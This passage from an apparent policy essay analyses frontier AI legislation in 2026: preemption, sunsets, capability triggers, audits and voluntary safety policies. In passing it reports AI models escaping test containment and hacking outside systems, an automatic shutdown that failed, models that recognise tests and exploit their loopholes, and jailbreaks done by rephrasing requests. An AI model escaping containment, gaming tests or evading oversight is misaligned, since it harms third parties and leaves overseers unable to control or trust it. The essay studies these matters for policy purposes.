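| End of safety duties | None given | None |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The narrower version won over some critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now backs the bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and complains that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The complaint about whistleblowers is slightly overstated, since the July text would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. But it would not protect an employee who did so from being fired.

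For frontier safety, the July preemption is harder to correct than the June one. The three subjects it covers are central to the state laws, and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The July bill would, however, require a report whenever a developer lost control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which California's law missed. But if the federal definitions had a different gap, no state could fill it, and Congress would have no deadline for doing so.

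The bill's duties would begin in stages. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing outside verifiers. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks, register and hire an auditor within a year. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, starting a year after one became available.

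As written, the preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, so California might have to stop enforcing its publication duty up to a year before the federal one began. The bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations, and companies and states would probably go to court over whether that includes existing laws. Congress could avoid the problem by starting the preemption of each subject on the day the matching federal duty begins.

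The July bill puts an expiry date on its strictest power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the secretary made a new finding based on current evidence. This seems a good use of a time limit, because officials could act quickly on weak evidence without a mistake lasting for years, and could keep a model that really was dangerous off the market for as long as they could justify it. The order could do little about a model whose weights were already public.

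The bill would also make the Commerce Department review its framework requirements every year and its size thresholds every two years. Neither review would require Congress to reconsider the preemption.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Rep. Lori Trahan helped lead a bipartisan effort to get House leaders to act immediately, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that month. Stan reports that their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws, while letting companies challenge a blocked release in court. The senators had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear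 whether the override would expire. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Sunsets that push in opposite directions

A sunset clause helps whoever would be better off if the provision ended, because those who want to keep it must find a majority to renew it. When safety duties are due to expire, their supporters need that majority, and developers can get their way by doing nothing. Developers need it when preemption is due to expire, since states get their powers back unless it is renewed.

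Because Congress often fails to pass anything, it matters a great deal which provisions have a sunset. Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of renewing an AI provision in the year it expires. A sunset on the safety duties would then give developers a 60% chance of being free of them, while a sunset on preemption would give states a 60% chance of regaining the power to regulate.

| | Safety duties continue | Safety duties expire |
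|---|---|---|
| **Preemption continues** | Federal duties only, as in the July bill | No federal duties, and states cannot replace them |
| **Preemption expires** | Federal duties, and states can add to them, as in the June draft | No federal duties, but states can write their own |

The top right combination is the one to avoid. A legislature could reach it by accident if it put an end date on a whole bill and later made only the preemption permanent, because the rest of the bill would then expire while the preemption stayed in force. Giving both the same end date and allowing them to be extended only together would prevent this.

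Congress could extend a temporary preemption clause indefinitely, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes. AI companies could get a renewal attached to a must-pass spending bill. The three-year limit in the June draft would have been a useful concession to the states, but it would not have guaranteed that preemption ended after three years.

### Lobbying and uncertainty

Every expiry date gives lobbyists a new chance to change the law. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks suit politicians partly because the beneficiaries have to keep seeking renewal, often with campaign donations. A permanent law would be worth more to whoever won it, so expiry dates may spread lobbying over time as well as increase it. This timing matters for AI because the companies' political spending has been growing fast. If Congress had passed the June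 draft at the end of 2026, renewal would have come up in 2029, when the industry might be much richer and more influential.

Expiry dates can also let an unrelated dispute block the renewal of a useful law. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government spending, and Congress revived it six weeks later for less than three months. Few people opposed the law itself, but Roll Call reported in June 2026 that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long renewal. The June draft would have extended the law to 2035.

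The more companies have to invest, the more this uncertainty costs them. American developers built about 13 gigawatts of wind power in 2012, when a federal tax credit was due to expire at year's end, but only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. Congress renewed the credit at the last moment, but by then developers had rushed to finish some projects and put off others. A temporary AI law that required expensive secure facilities might well have a similar effect, while a temporary duty to publish a framework would hardly change companies' plans.

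An expiring preemption clause would create a different kind of uncertainty, because a developer would know its federal duties but not which state rules might apply in three years. This burden would fall mainly on companies that can afford lawyers, because of the size thresholds in existing state laws. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring states to give a year's notice before new rules took effect.

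A legislature that wants frontier safety duties to last but doubts its own definitions could put an expiry date only on the parts most likely to become outdated, such as a particular test or a list of reportable incidents. An expert agency would then have to replace or reaffirm those parts, but the duty to test or report would continue even if the agency did neither.

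## Statutes with triggers and updating thresholds

A trigger starts a legal duty when a specified condition is met, whereas sunset clauses and phase-in dates take effect on fixed dates, however the technology has developed. Legislators who cannot tell when frontier models will become dangerous can pass a law now and delay its most burdensome duties until, for example, a model passes a particular test.

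### The parts of a trigger

The EU's AI Act already works this way for frontier models. Its trigger is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can't easily measure that, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

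Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the line, or after the company learns that one will. The company can argue that its model should not count, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act's duties for frontier models then apply. After six months, a company with new evidence can ask the Commission to reassess the designation and lift these duties.

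A law can get some of these parts right and others wrong. For example, a condition may describe a danger well even though nobody has a good way to measure it. A badly written rule for ending a duty can also undo the other parts. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception makes some sense in a voluntary promise, but a law has less need for it because the law can bind the rival too.

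### Possible conditions

| Condition | When it takes effect | How a company might avoid it | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Stay just below the line, or exploit unclear counting rules | Weakens as training methods improve |
| Spending on AI research | Before training, if plans count | Divide spending among related companies | Indirect, and misses cheap followers |
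| Revenue | Up to a year or more after a company grows | Delay selling products | Weak |
| Tested capability | Once a test detects the ability | Test badly or not at all | Strong if the test is good |
| Reported incident | After something has gone wrong | Fail to notice it or report it | Strong, but late |
| Date | On schedule | Lobby for a postponement | None |

A compute threshold takes effect early and looks precise, but compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute that a developer used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a failed run. A model that keeps learning after its release would raise a similar problem. States could answer these questions differently, so that one state covered a model and another exempted it, and companies could choose the counting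 method that kept them below the threshold.

Revenue is easier to check but can lag well behind the danger. California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a "large frontier developer" until January 2028. A company can also do advanced research for years without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had no product.

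Tested capability is the trigger most closely linked to danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous results, since finding one would bring them under the law. They also think the nature of the most worrying abilities, such as a tendency to deceive developers, is still too disputed for those abilities to determine whether the law applies at all.

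A reported incident works best as a trigger when early cases do little damage. The Hugging Face hack would have been a good trigger because it showed a serious ability and nobody was hurt. Waiting for an incident would be a terrible approach to biological weapons, because even the first case could do great damage.

A legislature should use different triggers for different duties, because no single trigger works well for all of them. The statute can use spending or compute to determine which companies must test their models, and the test results to determine which models need stronger protection. The duty to test then doesn't depend on test results, so a company can't avoid it by not testing.

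### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should mainly apply to companies, not to particular models or uses. Their sample clause covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute and infrastructure in less than ten days, so there would be little argument about whether such a law covered it.

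Their main reason is that many dangers come from how a company operates. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models secure. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. A law that regulates one model at a time could fail to cover all of these dangers.

This approach also avoids having to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, a question that Winter and Bullock say has already caused confusion under the EU's law. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would also report any big decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. This duty would have applied to all of Anthropic's 2026 models, including those below California's compute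 threshold.

The obvious way to evade the law is to split a company into several smaller ones. Banking and employment law already treat businesses under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers, a sham split would be easy to spot. Developers that follow the frontier at low cost are a much more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating the biggest companies would not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer.

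A spending threshold also can't show when a danger has arrived, since a company can spend billions on harmless models. It suits duties that a company can carry out all the time, such as testing and reporting, but not a ban on releasing a particular model. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*, which would certainly be above the line.)

California's SB 53 already uses company size as part of its test. The Carnegie Endowment describes the law as combining thresholds for developers with thresholds for models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination a sensible intermediate step.

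### The European Commission's power to update

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. Article 52(4) lets it update Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designating individual models, such as model size and number of users. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks.

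The Commission makes these changes by delegated act, which does not need the full legislative process. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by about 36% in three months and 59% in six. A new threshold would therefore be somewhat out of date when it took effect, but much less so than one that had to wait years for a new statute.

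The Commission does not appear to have used either power by early December 2026. France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also wanted a revision. In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published six studies on regulating these models, including work on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

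An internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official text of late July still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

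Updating the threshold is difficult partly because there are good arguments for moving it in either direction. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as weaker models cross it, but if it is meant to cover every model that could do serious harm, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the threshold, but a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will not become safe just because a better model exists in 2028.

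The power to designate individual models could catch dangerous ones below the threshold, but only if somebody notices them. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission had a chair and vice-chair by November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

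### California's yearly review

California's updating mechanism is much weaker. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation.

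The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including a preference for simple definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Companies can't test a model's capability before training it, so a definition they can apply that early is more likely to use compute or spending. But compute is hard for outsiders to check, and they overestimated the amount used for Claude models until Anthropic disclosed it. The department's review may therefore improve the threshold numbers, but it is less likely to lead to a trigger based on capability.

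The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and the department had not filed it by August, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, almost two months before the Hugging Face hack. The review covers only whom the law applies to, so it can't by itself fix the incident definition that let the hack go unreported.

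LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the state's expert report, warned that state agencies might lack the capacity or knowledge to update definitions well. It recommended predictable reviews, clear procedures, and a competent body with enough resources. California has a predictable review, and the quality of the review's first report will give some indication of whether the state also has the procedures and the body to do it well.

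Even a good update to the definitions might leave a large gap, because the department must keep them aimed at the frontier. California's legislators recognised this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Turning companies' if-then commitments into law

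Many voluntary safety frameworks already contain triggers based on capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out such commitments and that regulators might later enforce them.

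In his main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer could offer it only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

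The commitment is politically attractive because people can support it without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the danger is imminent expects strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than tests. Legislators could use this shared support to pass a strict duty before it costs anyone much.

Lawmakers couldn't simply copy the companies' documents. Karnofsky found that OpenAI and Anthropic had linked particular capabilities to particular protections, while Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the protections case by case. A law based on Google DeepMind's version would be clear about when a company had to act but vague about what it had to do.

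Companies have also had to act without knowing whether a model had reached the tripwire. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model's ability to help with biological and other weapons had reached that level. This is encouraging evidence that a voluntary trigger can work, but Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, and a less careful company could have decided that the same results required no action.

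California and New York already give these commitments some legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. But a developer can still rewrite a tripwire that its next model is about to reach. A legislature could make this harder by delaying any weaker version until, say, 90 days after publication, while letting stricter versions take effect at once.

### From test result to duty

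To see where such a law could fail, imagine that Congress passed this clause:

> A large developer must test each model during training and before release. If it cannot rule out that the model raises novices' success on the reference tasks by at least 10 percentage points, it must tell the agency within three days. It must then keep the weights in a secure facility, and may not release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. The agency may end these duties if new evidence shows that the model's effect is below the 10-point threshold.

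The reference tasks would be harmless laboratory work about as hard as the steps in making a biological weapon. Some novices would attempt them with the model and others without it.

The first dispute would probably be about what the test showed. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The measured increase is 10 percentage points, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true increase could be anywhere from about zero to 20. The developer could reasonably argue that the model might not help at all, and the agency that it might triple a novice's chances.

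The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the threshold. If the duty applied only when a trial proved a 10-point increase in novices' success rate, developers would have a reason to run trials too small to prove anything. Applying it when they "cannot rule out" that increase gives them a reason to run larger ones. Suppose about a tenth of novices succeed with or without the model. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the developer could not rule out a 10-point increase and the duty would apply. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 8 points and the developer could rule it out.

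The parties could also disagree about how the developer ran the test. A model may do much better with different instructions or extra tools, and Karnofsky notes that testers need skill and time to bring out its best performance. A model that has memorised similar tasks from its training data may seem more capable than it is.

Test results can also come too late. Laboratory trials can take months, and a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which is why the clause also requires tests during training. Karnofsky suggests starting with cheap tests that are easier than the real task, since a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire. He also suggests starting the protections when a model comes close to the tripwire. But once every leading model passes the cheap tests, those tests can no longer show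 that a model is far from the tripwire, and developers need the slow trial each time.

The agency then has to uphold the result, which might mean telling one of the world's most valuable companies to hold back its main product while a rival releases something similar. The pressure to back down would be strongest if the duty began only after a formal decision by the agency, because officials could avoid a conflict by asking for more evidence. Under this clause, the duty starts with the test result, and the agency has to act only to end the duty. The developer still runs the tests, so the agency needs the power to repeat them and to penalize false results.

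### Limits on delegation

The agency would also have to defend its decisions in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still give considerable weight to an agency's findings of fact, and they let an agency define a term when a statute expressly gives it that power, provided the agency stays within the statute's limits.

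A trigger can survive this change fairly well, because whether a trial could rule out a 10-point increase is mostly a question of fact. But after a year of litigation, a judge might disagree with the agency on a question of law, such as whether "release" includes giving the model to 10,000 selected users. Congress could reduce the risk by defining "release" itself and expressly letting the agency choose and update the reference tasks. Express authority would also help the agency meet the Court's 2022 requirement of clear permission for decisions of major importance.

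The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. The Supreme Court upheld a law with a trigger as early as 1813. The law revived a ban on trade with Britain once the president declared that France had stopped violating American trading rights. Congress had decided what would happen, and the president had only to find that the condition was met. A clause that names a specific danger and a specific duty is much easier to defend in court than one that lets an agency impose whatever rules it thinks AI needs.

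Winter and Bullock think flexible definitions are worth some loss of democratic accountability, a loss Congress can reduce by limiting the agency's authority and supervising it closely. But the more narrowly Congress writes the clause to satisfy judges, the more likely the clause is to miss a danger nobody foresaw. These federal rulings do not govern how California's courts review the state's agencies, so a state might have more room to experiment.

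### Does a trigger solve the dilemma?

A trigger reduces what legislators have to predict. They don't need to know when a model will be able to help a novice make a weapon, but they do need to know that this is the danger to look for and how to recognise it. Triggers therefore help a lot with dangers that experts have already described, but not at all with dangers nobody has thought of, as was the case with lead pollution in 1908.

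A trigger also changes who benefits from a deadlock. Once the law makes a strict duty start automatically, developers have to persuade Congress to stop it. This advantage may not last. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, if spending grew too fast. One cut took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to prevent later cuts and repealed the formula in 2015. An AI trigger might be harder to override, because the public would learn from its activation that a model could be dangerous, but the companies affected would also be far richer than the doctors were.

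Legislators can also choose the wrong condition. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI's behaviour looked deceptive or misaligned. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all the conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. Conditions chosen with hindsight are weak evidence of what anyone would have agreed to in 2020, but the example shows how easily people can get used to a warning sign by the time it appears.

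It could equally show that the 2020 condition would have been a bad law. Researchers first produced some of this behaviour in artificial experiments that harmed nobody, and a compulsory pause at that point might have been premature. Choosing a trigger therefore raises the Collingridge dilemma again, because a sensitive trigger may respond to a false alarm and a strict one may not take effect until the damage is done.

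Legislators can make that choice less risky by matching the duty to the strength of the evidence. SB 53, for example, requires only a report when a developer finds a model engaging in dangerous deception during testing, so a false alarm wastes some staff time. If the law required developers to stop development after the same test result, a false alarm could cost billions of dollars, and legislators would need much better evidence that the test works.

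## Judging which voluntary practices are ready for law

Frontier developers have tried out many safety practices since 2023, and some are much better tested than others. A legislature does not have to accept or reject them as a package. It can ask five questions about each one:

- Do the leading developers already do roughly the same thing?
- Can an outsider check whether a company has complied?
- Does the practice reduce risk?
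- How much would a compulsory version cost if it turned out to be a mistake?
- What happens if some companies drop the practice?

A practice that every developer follows is probably workable, but a law requiring it would change little until somebody stopped. A law could do much more when companies are abandoning a practice, though they may be abandoning it because it doesn't work.

A rough calculation shows how the questions fit together. Suppose that making a practice compulsory would bring a net benefit B if the practice works, compared with leaving it voluntary, and a net loss C if it does not. If p is the chance that it works, the law is worth passing when:

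p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a legal duty had a possible benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 1, to use invented figures, it would be worth enacting with just over a 9% chance of working. With a possible loss of 30, it would need more than a 75% chance. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the proof required for each practice should depend on its possible benefit and loss. The benefit is larger if companies are likely to drop the practice without a law.

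### Have companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made, using a detailed rubric that gave credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

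A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had disclosed nothing about that security, and it might have had good reasons for secrecy. The study therefore doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. But the public couldn't tell whether they had, which is a serious weakness in a promise nobody can enforce.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed what companies promise rather than what they disclose, scoring twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best parts of all twelve would have reached only 52%. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, but the results suggest that developers have converged on publishing a framework without agreeing on what to put in it.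 In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

Vague wording also makes broken promises hard to identify. Under the Seoul commitments, companies must be open about how they carry out their promises unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) argues that companies could share much more with little effort, because they already hold the information. He proposes that they publish some of it and send the sensitive parts only to governments.

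Some of the best evidence of lapses comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic listed ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company judged the risk minimal and doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. A law that imposed heavy fines for all such lapses would discourage companies from admitting them, so penalties should be low for small lapses that are promptly disclosed.

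### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained an unusually strong promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The 2024 version kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

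Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise would apply if even one competitor had a comparable model and could not make that case.

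The rewrite strengthened Anthropic's commitment to disclosure, although it weakened the promise to stop. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and omits information that outsiders would need to judge it, the company must get an independent review and ask the reviewer to publish the findings. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

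Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that the federal government had done little about safety, and that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that people easily got the impression that the commitments were binding, and that Anthropic was responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises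 worthless.

That last conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did build the safeguards it had promised for its 2025 models. But a promise that a company can revise when rivals do not match it protects least when competition is fiercest, which makes a law on safeguards more valuable. At the same time, Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds makes a law built on similar thresholds less likely to work.

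A company that makes a weaker promise may still stop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, and it can end a voluntary pause just as freely.

### How reliable are capability tests?

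More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio produced the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. The report found that it had become harder to test models reliably before release. Models had become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

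Anthropic can no longer learn much about its models' biological weapons risk from quick tests. The models pass most of them, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but does not show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, is even harder to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from November 2026. In the first, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

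Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But in a statute, the difference could decide whether any duty applied. Anthropic had clarified this threshold in April, after readers noticed that doubling the rate of progress could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In May it revised a separate threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Correcting the original wording would have taken much longer if it had been in a statute.

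Protection against known kinds of biological weapon is much closer to being ready. Anthropic says the stricter safeguards it turned on in May 2025 proved feasible at reasonable cost, and some other developers have adopted similar filters. The safeguards are also becoming easier to test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company's automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters had at least matched the outside testers it pays to do the same. Anthropic did the comparison itself, so a regulator would want to repeat it.

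In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes ahead. It still regards a full safety case, as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Legislators could therefore require the documentation now without treating it as proof that a model is safe.

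### What the incidents of 2026 add

The incidents of 2026 strongly support compulsory reporting. After the July hack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had left the test environment, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. Three cases in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000, so the law should require developers to look for incidents, because a law that only required them to report what they happened to notice would probably miss many.

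After the July hack, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one was a June breach of an Australian government website, which the authorities did not hear about until September. OpenAI may not have discovered the breach immediately, but three months is a long time for a victim to go without a warning.

OpenAI's attempts to stop its own models show how immature that practice was. It paused some training for two weeks after the hack and announced tighter security in August (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 20 September another model escaped its restricted environment, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were not enough (2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The monitoring system raised an alert within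 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

In November OpenAI described a new system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That would be a large improvement, and an inspector could check it with an unannounced drill. A law requiring companies to have a working emergency stop and practise using it is therefore fairly easy to enforce, as long as legislators leave the engineering to the companies. Giving officials the power to order a stop is much harder to get right.

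The incidents also exposed uncertainty in the strictest existing law, the EU's AI Act. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research applies to such testing. A new law could avoid this dispute by expressly covering models that a company is still training or testing.

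### Who would audit the developers?

Under the White House accord of September 2026, a committee of each developer's board should make sure that the company fixes any problems its outside evaluators find. President Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A company that openly abandoned audits might still damage its reputation. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

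Anthropic has gone further by working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, proposes making such evaluators part of federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI advances. His support is some evidence that the practice is workable, but a company that already has evaluators would also spend less than its rivals to comply with the law.

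Finding good auditors is harder than agreeing to have them. Anthropic calls its plan for outside review an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. The company wants reviewers whose income does not depend on AI companies, which rules out many of the people who know the subject best.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that insurers could do some of the checking, since they would have to pay if a developer caused a disaster. He favours a narrow insurance mandate, in which a specialised insurer covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks, over a broad and shallow one. He also describes critics' examples of insurers that charged too little or encouraged box-ticking by clients. Trout works for an AI insurance company. Insurers have very little experience of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

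Legislators can start by requiring audits of whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and reported its incidents. An auditor can check these things without deciding whether the model is safe, and Anthropic already plans a yearly outside check of this sort. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough takes much more expertise, so a law could require that kind of audit later.

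### The five practices compared

| | Publishing a framework | Reporting incidents | Outside audits | Capability tests tied to safeguards | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do developers converge?** | On publishing, but not on contents | Several disclose, but on their own terms | In principle, but methods differ | On testing for some dangers, but not on thresholds | Too little is public to tell |
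| **Can outsiders check?** | Easily | Partly, since companies can miss or hide cases | Easily for procedure, with difficulty for quality | Only by repeating the tests | Yes, with a drill |
| **Does it reduce risk?** | Indirectly, by exposing weak plans | Yes, because victims and other developers can respond | Probably, if auditors are able and independent | Yes for known dangers, if the tests work | Yes, except for published weights |
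| **Cost of a mistaken mandate** | Low | Low, mostly unnecessary reports | Moderate, including false reassurance | High if a bad test delays a safe model or clears a dangerous one | Low for drills, high for official orders |
| **If some companies drop it** | Outsiders can no longer compare them | Victims may never find out | Only the careful companies get checked | Careful companies fall behind and may drop it too | A single failure can harm outsiders |
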